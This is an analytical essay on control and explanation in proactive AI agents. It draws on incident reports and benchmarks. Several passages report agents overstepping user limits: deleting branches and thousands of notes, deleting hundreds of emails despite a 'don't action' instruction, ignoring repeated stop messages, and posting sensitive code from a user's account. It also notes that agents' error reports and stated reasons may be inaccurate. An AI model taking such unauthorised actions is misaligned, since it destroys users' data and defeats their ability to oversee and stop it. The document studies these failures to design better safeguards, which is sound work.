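Users may misunderstand what they are approving even when they take their time and pay attention. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people noticed and understood the permissions that Android phones then listed before installing an app. It found that 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during installation, although a log would have recorded consent every time. In an online survey, only 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

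People can also make safer choices without understanding any better. For *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie, Reeder and colleagues redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe option more prominent. Nearly 30% more users stayed safe, but the team concluded that it had failed to write a warning people understood. Making one option prominent works well in a browser because turning back is nearly always safe, but an approval prompt from a personal agent seldom has an option that is right for everyone. If a dot proposes to switch the woman's internet plan, a brighter button won't help her decide whether to accept.

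The dots' sign-in prompt can easily cause such misunderstandings. A user who approves a login to her internet provider may believe that she is letting the dot look at one bill, when she has given it access to the account until the session ends. OpenAI's help pages explain this, but she may not have read them, and a record of her tap would be the same whether or not she had.

Complaints are an unreliable measure of whether approvals work, because people report only what they notice. KBY Technologies suggests that a long run of British users reporting no unwanted actions would be a sign that the approvals work. Such a record would offer some reassurance about conspicuous mistakes, such as an email to the wrong person. But someone who approved a contract without realising how long it lasted may not complain until she tries to leave.

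A company could find out more with fairly little effort. Right after a small random sample of approvals, it could ask the user what she expects the agent to do next and how long she thinks her permission will last, then compare her answers with what the agent did. Users already get too many prompts, so the company would have to ask each person rarely.

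## Reports of agents that crossed users' limits

A company can catch misunderstandings early by asking users what they think they have approved. Most people who complain publicly about their agents discovered the misunderstanding only after an agent had deleted, changed or published something. Their reports describe in detail how limits fail. Researchers have also measured how often agents exceed users' limits, but only in simulated tasks.

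### How 1,161 issue reports became 30 episodes

In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, for complaints about three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The first search covered only Claude Code and Codex, and Yan read 16 of the reports it found in full. A wider search found 1,161 reports, including those 16. A script ranked them by whether they described a consequential action, an expectation about control, and an attempt to stop the agent or recover. Yan reviewed the 90 highest-ranked new reports, starting with extracts for most of them.

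| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports from the wider search | 1,161 |
| Reports with a recorded decision to include or exclude | 106 |
| Reports included | 28 |
| Episodes in those reports | 30 |

There are more episodes than reports because three people described their own cases in one discussion. To qualify, a report had to show what the user wanted, what limit they expected, and a consequential action or change. It also had to show either that the agent crossed the limit or that an attempt to stop it or recover had failed.

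Dividing 30 by 1,161 gives 2.6%, but this is not a failure rate, because Yan never made a decision on most of the reports, chose search terms that would find trouble, and had no count of sessions without trouble.

The proportions within the 30 episodes call for similar caution, because the ranking favoured people who write detailed reports. Each new batch of 30 reports still contained four or five technical problems that Yan had not seen before, so reading further would probably have revealed more. Yan classified all the episodes alone, with suggestions from an AI assistant, and did not carry out a planned consistency check.

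### What people thought would hold the agent back

Yan uses the term "perceived control contract" for the boundary a person relies on when they let an agent continue without asking again. No one formally agrees to this boundary, and the agent may have no information about it. For example, the woman with the internet bill might believe that her agent will never switch her plan because she wrote a rule against it, a help page says it asks before making bookings, and it has never tried to switch her plan before. But its past behavior doesn't guarantee that it won't try in the future.

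Yan sorts the differences between what people relied on and what the software enforced into four gaps.

| Gap | What happened | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Broken hard control | The person understood an enforced limit correctly, but it failed | 3 |
| Unclear enforcement | A control worked as built, but the person couldn't see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 |
| Instruction mistaken for an enforced rule | The person relied on text that the model might not follow | 5 |
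| Unseen capability | The person didn't know the agent or tool could do something | 5 |

A Gemini CLI user wrote rules to block dangerous commands, including any that deleted a branch, which is a separate line of work in a coding project. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch twice. The branch survived in a remote copy. Another contributor reproduced the fault and found that the program loaded the rules but did not apply them to shell commands. The user had chosen an enforced control and checked that it was on, and could have discovered the fault only by trying to delete something unimportant.

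A Claude Code user kept safety rules in a subfolder and expected them to apply whenever the agent worked there, as the documentation suggested. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. Under another setting, the agent favored shell commands, so it edited files without loading the rules. One command put an invisible character into a document and corrupted it. The user noticed days later, after the damaged version had reached the backups, so restoring from them brought the corruption back.

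Another Gemini CLI user relied on an instruction to leave recent files alone, show the old unused ones first and then delete them. The agent deleted thousands of current notes, and there was no backup. A commenter pointed out that the instruction had no punctuation and was easy to misread, so the agent may have misunderstood it rather than ignored it. An enforced approval prompt would have given the user a chance to catch either mistake.

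It's hard for users to forbid something they don't know an agent can do, such as copying their email address into their code. The address one person used to sign in went into the model's context, the text it works from, and then appeared in ten saved versions of that person's code.

Yan concludes that making existing controls more reliable would not fix most of these failures, because people also need to see what each control covers. The cases support this, but the 17-to-3 split depends on one person's classification. For example, a user who had read the documentation could reasonably call the subfolder rules broken. For one of the three broken controls, a schedule capped at 17 runs that supposedly started 116, the only evidence is the user's own analysis of the logs.

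Hidden limits can also stop an agent from doing what its user wants. In three episodes, software blocked actions that people had clearly authorised. Some Codex users had given the agent full access and turned approval prompts off, but it still couldn't delete files they had checked and told it to delete. The only explanation was "blocked by policy", and with prompts off, users had no way to approve the deletion. One user took the app's code apart and found that a hidden saved setting was overriding the one shown on screen.

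### Noticing too late, and stopping too little

In 16 of the 30 episodes, people noticed the problem only after it had done damage. In nine, they noticed during the action, and in five, they noticed after the action but before it had any further effects. Nobody noticed before the action began. This is largely a selection effect, because someone who spots a bad action in advance can usually prevent it and then has no incident to report.

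When people intervened, they fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. In the rest, people didn't try to intervene or the outcome is unknown.

A stop command can fail even when the agent obeys it. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" because the agent was making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work. A Codex user stopped a stalled step, but the next message restarted it. In another Codex case, one part of the software reported an error although another part had already made the change. The error led to a retry, which duplicated the work.

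Suppose a user stops her agent after it has cancelled her old internet plan but before it has ordered the new one. The agent stops as instructed, but she will have no internet from Friday. To fix this, she needs to know which steps the agent completed, not just that it stopped.

Recovery can add to the confusion. After two restarts, one Codex user found that a recent conversation had disappeared and an old checkpoint had come back with a "Continue" button. The user didn't press it, because it might have repeated steps that had real effects. In a related group of reports, the history on the screen jumped back to an earlier point, although the later work was still saved on disk. Yan traced this to code that couldn't read a usage figure stored as a decimal. A fix prevented new cases but did not repair the affected histories, so users edited the saved files by hand.

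The users in Yan's study were mostly experienced developers who had logs and often the source code. Yan suspects that people using consumer agents would find recovery harder. This seems likely, but the study has no evidence about them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures, adds that users may regain control only after an important action has begun or finished, leaving them little or no time to intervene.

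### Summer Yue's inbox

In the best-known case of an agent ignoring a limit, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw to manage her email in February 2026. This is the same open-source agent that emailed a professor without showing students the text first. It had worked well for weeks on a small practice inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

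OpenClaw started deleting emails. Yue's screenshot shows the commands arriving in a chat on her phone, one of them labelled a "nuclear option" for nearly everything older than 15 February. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept going. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She later told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she had killed all the processes on the machine (IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*). The agent said that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails (Landymore, *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*).

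Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and everything an agent reads, including emails, counts towards the limit. When the agent reaches the limit, the software replaces earlier text with a shorter version. Yue said her real inbox was big enough to trigger this and that her instruction was lost in the process.

That is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said it did, and that it had violated the instruction. Its answer is poor evidence against her explanation, because her question had just reminded it. Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to be proactive. In posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in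 the agent's files, but might have missed something.

In Yan's terms, Yue mistook an instruction for an enforced rule. Her attempts to stop the agent seem to have failed for a different reason. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told her OpenClaw had a built-in response to a plain "stop". All of her messages contained other words. If the commenters were right, she had a working stop command on her phone but couldn't see that adding other words would keep it from working, which is a case of unclear enforcement.

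The developers soon added more stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", in test version 2026.2.24 (release notes, OpenClaw, 2026). With that version, Yue's 6:01 message would probably have stopped the agent. Her 6:02 message is still not on the list, and a stop phrase must stand alone, according to the same notes. A user watching her emails disappear is unlikely to word her messages that carefully.

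Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said that success with the practice inbox had made her overconfident. Her trust may have been well calibrated for that inbox. But the practice inbox never filled the agent's context, so she couldn't tell from those weeks whether the agent would retain her instruction when working on a much larger inbox.

After the deletions, the agent saved her instruction as a permanent rule in its memory file. Tom's Hardware notes that such a file survives compaction, so the agent is less likely to lose the rule, but the model may still not follow it. Read-only access to the inbox, like the access OpenAI's dots have during background research, would have made the deletions impossible.

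### How often agents exceed their authority in tests

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how often agents overstep when nothing blocks them from doing so. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. They rebuilt these as tasks with simulated accounts and files, then varied details such as the setting to produce 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and healthcare.

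Each task comes with an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions that the user has not authorised. Every task can be completed without taking any of these actions. A run counts as a violation if the agent takes at least one of them, whether or not this does any harm. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent found the right fix but also posted sensitive code to the forum from the user's account, so it completed the task and committed a violation.

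The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They ran each model at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools). Of the 6,864 runs, 19.2% contained a violation.

| Runs | Share with a violation |
|---|---|
| Best and worst combinations of model, effort and framework | 10.5% and 26.6% |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
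| Matched tasks with ordinary pressures and with malicious instructions | 23.5% and 17.6% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing, and did not ask | 14.0% and 21.6% |

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. This applies only to tasks like theirs, which all derive from cases in which an agent had overstepped and all contain some pressure to do so again. Most everyday requests probably contain less pressure. But the test also misses any overstepping outside its list of actions, and each run lasted at most five minutes. The figure therefore can't show how often agents cross limits in real use or provide the rate missing from Yan's incidents.

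Agents violated their limits more often under ordinary pressures than when a document or message contained malicious instructions, so defences against attackers would not address much of the problem. One ordinary pressure is a large collection of material, which causes the agent to lose an early detail about what it may do. This closely resembles Yue's explanation. Other pressures include a vague instruction and a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut.

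Agents may ask more in tasks where the limit is easier to recognise, and the researchers did not randomly assign which agents asked, so these results do not establish that agents should ask more often. The simulated user also answered every question and was told to refuse every listed violation, whereas a person with approval fatigue might approve some. About one in seven runs in which the agent asked something before finishing still contained a violation.

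It isn't always clear what counts as a violation. An AI model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdicts on 97. In one disputed run, the user had told the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The person considered this a violation, but the model hadn't marked it as one. Two users could easily disagree in the same way.

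Checking only whether an agent completed its task is a poor way to find violations. Of the 6,327 runs in which the agent completed its task, 19.1% contained a violation, about the same as the overall rate. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act for patients, defines violations differently but supports the same conclusion. Agents achieved everything required in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921, most often by acting without a necessary permission. The share of successful runs in which agents broke a rule rose from 11% in the simplest simulated settings to 45% in the hardest.

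### Automation surprise

Airline pilots had similar trouble with automation decades ago. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) use the term "automation surprise" for when a crew doesn't expect what the automation does or fails to do. It starts when the crew thinks the system is set to do one thing but it will actually do another.

The gap often involves modes, which are settings that change how a machine behaves or interprets an input. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a cockpit display where pilots entered a vertical speed or a flight path angle, depending on the mode. A speed of 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees. A pilot who had lost track of the mode could enter a sensible number and get the wrong descent.

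Modes can also change without a direct command. In one accident, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. At that point, the selection also switched the aircraft into a different descent mode. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover because the engines were idling.

Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission that included an aborted takeoff. During the takeoff, 65% did not realise that the automation was controlling the engines' thrust, so they didn't disengage it. Only four pilots managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those was following standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing. A few of the pilots who got it wrong could describe the settings correctly afterwards. They knew how the automation worked but didn't apply that knowledge in time,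 so a better explanation before the flight might not have helped them.

According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when a system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Proactive agents meet the first condition by definition. One of Yan's cases meets the other two. A Claude Code user turned on a "demo mode" meant for screen sharing, and it silently disabled the user's project permissions and automatic checks for three days. The tool's diagnostic reported no problem.

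Crews usually discovered such misunderstandings from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, much as most of the people in Yan's episodes noticed a problem from its effects. Yue, by contrast, could see the commands on her phone while the agent was still deleting, but she had no working way to respond. Woods and Sarter warned that showing people what a machine is doing helps little unless they can also direct it. They criticised designs that leave only a choice between full automation and taking over completely, as Yue did when she killed every process on the computer.

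The comparison with aircraft has limits. A cockpit mode is a definite state, so a display can show it. An agent's software could show that an instruction is still in the model's context, but not that the model will follow it. Pilots also train for failures and are paid to monitor the aircraft, while people use personal agents so that they don't have to monitor the work themselves.

As agents become more capable, people may find it harder to step in reliably, because the situations that need a person are rare and unfamiliar. Passi applies this older idea, known as the "irony of automation", to AI agents. Yue's agent had worked well for weeks, so she had little reason to practise stopping it from her phone.

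## Designs that join control with explanation

Summer Yue could see what her agent was doing but couldn't stop it. The Gemini CLI user had rules that looked active but didn't work. Some designers have tried to join control and explanation, so that users can go straight from an explanation to a setting and see the effect of changing it.

### Correcting an email sorter through its explanations

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested this idea on a program that sorts email. In explanatory debugging, the program shows why it made each prediction, and the user corrects the program by editing the explanation. Their prototype, EluciDebug, listed the words it used to tell hockey messages from baseball messages, with bars showing how strongly each word pointed to each sport. Users could add words, remove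 them, drag a bar up or down, or file a message in the right folder as an example. Arrows then showed which predictions had become more or less certain, and a grey background marked messages that had switched folders. Users could undo any number of changes.

This required a method simple enough to show in full. EluciDebug used naive Bayes, which estimates how likely a word is in each folder by counting:

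Probability of a word in a folder = (its real + imaginary appearances there) ÷ (real + imaginary appearances of all words there)

Dragging a word's bar up adds imaginary appearances of that word. If the word has appeared four times and the user's change adds four imaginary appearances, those four would hardly matter once the word has really appeared 40 times. The program therefore raises them to 40, which keeps the proportion the user chose. An instruction to a language model has no similar mechanism to preserve its influence. Yue believed that her instruction disappeared when the software shortened the agent's context.

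In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. The program started with five examples for each sport and 1,185 unsorted messages. One group used EluciDebug, while the other used a version without explanations that only let them file messages.

| Measure | Explanations and word controls (40 people) | Filing messages only (37 people) |
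|---|---|---|
| Messages filed, on average | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy score of the sorter they used | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy score recalculated with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the sorter, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Helpfulness, out of 6 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

The accuracy score, F1, ranges from 0 to 1. It falls when the program puts messages in the wrong folder or misses messages that belong in a folder.

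People with the explanations built a better sorter from about a quarter as many examples, and each of their corrections improved it about twice as much. But the other group's sorter used only ten words at a time. When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the scores using every word in the filed messages, the people who had filed many messages scored higher. Editing explanations is therefore most useful when examples are scarce, as they will be for some of a personal agent's tasks. The woman with the internet bill, for example, changes providers only every few years, so an agent will see few examples.

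The 52% gain in understanding is less impressive than it looks, partly because people who had used the explanations could see a list of important words during the test and the others could not. Most people in both groups also got every question about folder size wrong, although it affected the predictions and EluciDebug had explained it. The experiment introduced the explanations and the word controls together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Kulesza and colleagues expect explanations to frustrate people who can't act on them, but they did not test this.

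DoubleAgents, the seminar-organising system, later let users edit the written rule behind each plan. These edits are less certain to have an effect than edits to EluciDebug's word list, which was part of the calculation itself, because a language model has to select and interpret the rules in DoubleAgents.

### What the design principles rest on

Three sets of design principles recommend something like this combination, on very different evidence.

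| Principles | Where they came from | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Horvitz (1999), 12 principles | Expert judgement and building LookOut | When several users were ready for help with scheduling |
| Amershi and colleagues (2019), 18 guidelines | More than 150 recommendations from companies, articles and research | Whether 49 practitioners found them relevant and clear |
| Zhu and colleagues (2026), 14 principles | 106 research papers | How well nine released agents followed them |

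Horvitz recommends that users be able to start and stop the agent easily, refine its work, and reject an offer with little effort. He also recommends that an agent do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. For example, LookOut opened a whole week of the calendar when it couldn't identify the day of a meeting. These recommendations come from Horvitz's experience as a designer, and the paper reports no experiment comparing LookOut with a version that doesn't follow them.

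*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) recommends that a system make clear why it did something, let people correct it, and show how a correction will affect its future behaviour. The paper also recommends global settings for what the system monitors and how it behaves. Practitioners looked for examples of all 18 guidelines in 20 products, such as music apps and voice assistants. They found 313 cases of a product following a guideline and 277 of a product breaking one. The guideline on explaining why the system did something was among the most often broken.

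This is evidence that practitioners can recognise the guidelines and that products often neglect them, but the study did not measure whether following them helps users. It also provides little evidence about proactive agents. Several practitioners thought the guideline on timing did not apply because their product acted only when asked.

The principles from Zhu and colleagues have more experiments behind them. In one experiment, people preferred to share the repair of a misunderstanding with the chatbot rather than leave it all to the chatbot or do it all themselves. In other research, people worked better with an agent whose errors followed a pattern than with one whose errors were random, because they could learn to compensate. Other principles rest partly on design proposals and theory. Three of the researchers rated the nine agents themselves, so those ratings are expert judgements too.

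Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the experiments used scripted agents that could do only one kind of task. They argue that their principles should still outlast any one technology because they concern the relationship between person and agent. This is convincing for the advice to let people override an agent, which people need however the agent works. It is less convincing for the advice on predictable errors, because the designer of an agent based on a language model may be unable to make its errors follow a pattern.

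### Three explanations for work with many steps

Agents that divide a job into many steps, or among several smaller agents, give users more to understand than EluciDebug's list of words. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) propose three types of explanation for these agents and suggest letting users choose which ones they see and when.

An action-process explanation covers what the agent did or plans to do, in what order and why. For the internet bill, it might list reading the bill, getting three quotes and choosing the cheapest. Jang and Sundar think such an explanation is most useful before the work starts, when the user can still correct a misunderstanding.

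An uncertainty explanation covers what the agent assumed, such as that the woman will stay at her present address for a year, and where the agent is most likely to be wrong. She needs this explanation most, but it is also the hardest to produce reliably. An agent can't list a house move as an uncertainty if it never considered one. Jang and Sundar partly concede this when they note that a model may not detect gaps in its own knowledge.

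A coordination explanation shows how several agents reached a result and whether they worked independently. Suppose three agents recommend the same internet plan. The woman may take this as three opinions, but if all three agents used the same price-comparison site, it is closer to one. Jang and Sundar call this mistake the consensus heuristic. They also warn that people may trust an agent more because it has a specialist's title. Their proposal to label each agent with its role, such as "Curator", might increase trust in the same way.

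Their position paper reports no study of its own. To support customisation, they cite an experiment in which people felt more in control when they could set the tone and length of an AI's answers. The experiment measured perceived control, and the tone of an answer has no effect on what an agent may do. Customisation could even make over-reliance worse, because people who trust their agent too much are the most likely to turn off the uncertainty explanations.

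### Privacy settings from installation to removal

Most of the controls discussed so far apply while an agent is working. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) extends them to the whole period from the agent's arrival to its removal.

| Stage | Question for the woman with the internet bill |
|---|---|
| Presence | May an update add an agent to her email program, and may it run in the background? |
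| Collection | May it keep a copy of the bill once it has compared plans? |
| Use and sharing | May the company use the bill for advertising or training, let staff read it, or pass it on? |
| Persistence | After the switch, should the agent leave, wait until she asks for it, or keep watching? |
| Autonomy | Which steps may it take alone? |

The persistence stage fills a gap, because a user might be glad to have an agent find her a plan this month without wanting it to read her email for the next five years. Kochar and colleagues separate three permissions: to remain, to start something new, and to spread to other apps or devices.

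They built eight prototypes to show that software can enforce such choices. In one, a travel-booking agent took four of its six actions without the user's approval when the platform's default settings counted as consent. When only the user's own choices counted, the agent had to ask about anything she hadn't explicitly allowed, and it declined to act if she wasn't there to answer. In another, a productivity assistant gained an email tool and a behaviour-tracking tool six months after the user signed up, and both stayed off until she approved them.

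The prototypes also show that a privacy setting can leave some recording or inference in place. In one, a user's privacy choice stopped cooperating websites from recording her agent's requests, but the company that ran the agent kept nearly the same log as before. In another, the system still inferred facts about the user's health and money from her searches, then discarded them. A user can check what an agent stores on her own computer, but she has to trust what a company tells her about the data it deletes from its servers.

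Kochar and colleagues also examined the documentation of 30 AI products and found 788 settings and actions for limiting data use or AI behaviour. The documentation gave the default state for only 40% of them. For the rest, users would have to find and open a setting to learn whether it was on. The researchers did not check whether the settings work or test their framework with users.

By default, the framework does not let an agent start any task for a user. This protects people who never open the settings page, but some of them also leave their bills unopened. They would get no help unless the company asked whether they wanted it.

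### Five pairs for the internet bill

The most important controls and explanations for a proactive agent fall into five pairs. The table shows what the woman might see next to each control, and the last column marks which pairs the experiments discussed so far have tested.

| Control | Explanation beside it | Tested together? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception setting | Read this week: 14 emails from companies, including your internet bill. Personal emails opened: none. | No |
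| Initiative ceiling | No message about the $18 increase. Reason recorded: an email mentions a house move. | No |
| Permission | Price falls by $18. A 12-month contract starts at your current address. Software blocks any sign-up you haven't approved. | Partly |
| Stop or undo | Stopped. Old plan cancelled from Friday. New plan not ordered. | No |
| Correction | Ask about every contract longer than a month: this time only, until you move, or always? | Yes, for sorting email |

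**Perception setting and what the agent read.** One of Yan's cases supports this pair. Someone's email address ended up in saved code, and a list of what the agent had read would have given that person a chance to notice. The list should come from the software that opens the files, because a model's summary of what it read may leave things out. It also has to include what the agent read but didn't use, or it will falsely reassure people who object to being overheard. SpotMe offers both the setting and the record, but Khan and colleagues had no comparison group without the record.

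**Initiative ceiling and why the agent spoke or stayed silent.** Some of SpotMe's users took its silence for a delay until they saw its record of silent decisions. LookOut had a much simpler solution in 1999. Users who had set it to act only when asked could have a red tick appear on its icon whenever it would otherwise have stepped in, and could point at the icon to see what it would have done. The ticks give users some evidence of how good a silent agent's judgement is. The woman could keep the ceiling at silence for three months, look at the ticks, and then decide whether to raise it. She may not look, though. Beretta and Rinzivillo's argument suggests that people seldom read explanations they can't act on, so the tick should probably come with a button that accepts the help.

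**One design asks for permission and explains what will change and what enforces the limit.** The plan-review experiment by He and colleagues tested part of this design. More people noticed the missing currency sale in the result than in the plan, so an approval prompt might work better if it showed the expected end state, such as "euros bought: 10,000; dollars sold: 0", instead of a list of steps. Ordinary software would have to calculate that state from the planned actions, because the model that wrote the plan could repeat its mistake when predicting the result.

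He and colleagues did not test information about enforcement, although unclear enforcement was the most common gap in Yan's episodes. A label could at least show whether a limit is enforced or is only a written instruction, but labels can be wrong too, as the Gemini CLI user found. A button that tests the limit by attempting a harmless forbidden action, such as signing up for a dummy contract, would provide better evidence that it works.

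**Stop and undo controls that show the resulting state.** In many of Yan's episodes, stepping in did not fully contain the problem. After a user presses stop, the software should therefore list what the agent finished, what it didn't, and what the user can still reverse. It should draw this list from the internet provider's records where possible, because the agent's own error reports can be wrong, as one Codex user found. EluciDebug could offer unlimited undo because everything it changed was inside the program. An undo button for the woman's agent might only be able to start a cancellation request, and it should be labelled that way.

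Kulesza and colleagues tested a design that lets people correct the system and shows them which future behaviour will change. People did use it. On average, participants added 34.5 words and removed 8.2, including most of the ten that EluciDebug had started with. For a personal agent, the main difficulty is deciding how widely a correction should apply. One SpotMe user suspected that a single negative comment had made it quieter later on, which he hadn't intended. When Amershi's team tried out an early version of the guidelines, several of the specialists evaluating them mistook settings that apply everywhere for corrections of a single result.

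The agent can make the scope of a correction explicit by asking, "This time only, until you move, or always?" It could also replay past cases and show which decisions the new rule would have changed, similar to how EluciDebug marked the messages that switched folders. The woman might find that "always ask about contracts longer than a month" would also have stopped the agent from renewing her library card, and narrow the rule.

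### Explanations that persuade without informing

Putting an explanation next to an approval button may just lead people to approve more often. In the checklist study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people became more confident in wrong answers without catching more of them. Jang and Sundar cite research in which people failed to notice an obvious bias in an AI's training data even when a clear visual explanation showed it.

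The best response is to show facts the user can check against what she knows. For example, the woman knows she is moving, but the agent may not. If it tells her "This contract lasts 12 months at your current address", she can notice the mistake, which she couldn't do from "This plan offers the best value". This won't help with facts she can't judge, such as whether the new provider's network is reliable. Designers can test whether an explanation informs people by including wrong proposals and counting how many people reject them. If the explanation raises approvals of right and wrong proposals equally, it has persuaded people without helping them tell the two apart.

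A deeper objection is that an agent's stated reason may not be the real one. Kulesza and colleagues' first principle is that an explanation must be sound, meaning true of the system it describes. They warn that designers who explain a neural network as if it were a simple decision tree are explaining a different model. The researchers could avoid this problem by choosing naive Bayes, but nobody can build a capable personal agent with naive Bayes, and a language model's stated reasons are not guaranteed to be sound.

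However, much of what the woman needs to know doesn't depend on the model's reasons. Ordinary software can record which emails the agent opened, which setting blocked an action and what the contract contains. Designers can present the model's own account separately and label it as such. They can also test that account by deleting the email about the move from a copy of the inbox and running the agent on it several times. If the agent still stays silent, that email probably wasn't the reason. This is too slow for every decision, but a company could do it for a sample and publish how often the stated reasons pass the test.

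### Too many settings, or an interface that chooses for the user

Five pairs of controls and explanations could overwhelm people. SpotMe's three channels, three ceilings and eight kinds of support allow 6,144 combinations. The products that Kochar and colleagues audited averaged about 26 settings and actions each. The researchers warn that people could learn to click away additional privacy controls, as they did with cookie banners, and recommend user studies before anyone standardises the controls.

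One answer is to show each control only when something happens that it could change. The woman would then see the setting for contract length when the agent proposes a contract, and would never see the one for medical insurance if the agent never touches her insurance. The EluciDebug study offers some support for this, since it found no evidence that editing explanations felt like more work than filing messages. But people used EluciDebug for half an hour and had nothing else to do. These controls also don't help with events the user never sees, so the most dangerous actions still need safe defaults.

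The interface can also adjust itself to the task and the user. Amazon Science's *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* (2026) describes a prototype with "responsive salience", in which a second agent monitors how complex and risky the task is and how comfortable the user seems. When risk rises or trust appears low, the interface adds fuller explanations and more approval prompts. It returns to normal when confidence recovers or the task ends. Users can override the changes. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) similarly recommends that systems reveal more of their reasoning or future actions in unfamiliar tasks, where people's mental models are weak.

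For the internet bill, the interface might show a one-line notice about the price increase but a full page before a 12-month contract, so that the serious prompt looks different from the trivial one.

Using low trust as a signal to show more information is harder to defend, because users who trust the agent too much then see the least, and they are the ones likely to approve a bad contract. To calibrate trust, the interface would have to show more when trust is too high for the task. The risk signal makes up for this only if the monitoring agent detects the risk, and it may also lack information about the house move.

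Amazon Science reports early user testing but gives no numbers. Some people found the fuller mode exhausting, and others welcomed the guidance. One participant wanted to see the agent's plan before it started, but didn't want to have to approve everything. Several participants did not notice the adjustments until the researchers pointed them out, which Amazon Science takes as a sign that a well-adjusted interface can feel seamless.

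It could equally be a warning, because people who don't notice that the agent now shows fewer approval prompts may believe it still asks. Pilots had the same trouble with modes that changed without a direct command. Zhu and colleagues recommend that agents adapt to the user's current state and also that they behave consistently, and these two recommendations are in tension here.

As a compromise, the interface could add explanations and prompts by itself, but only the user could remove a prompt that she had set or come to expect. If it added a prompt for the internet contract and she approved the switch, it would have to ask her before it stopped asking about contracts. She would have to answer one more question, but she would then know which actions still needed her approval.
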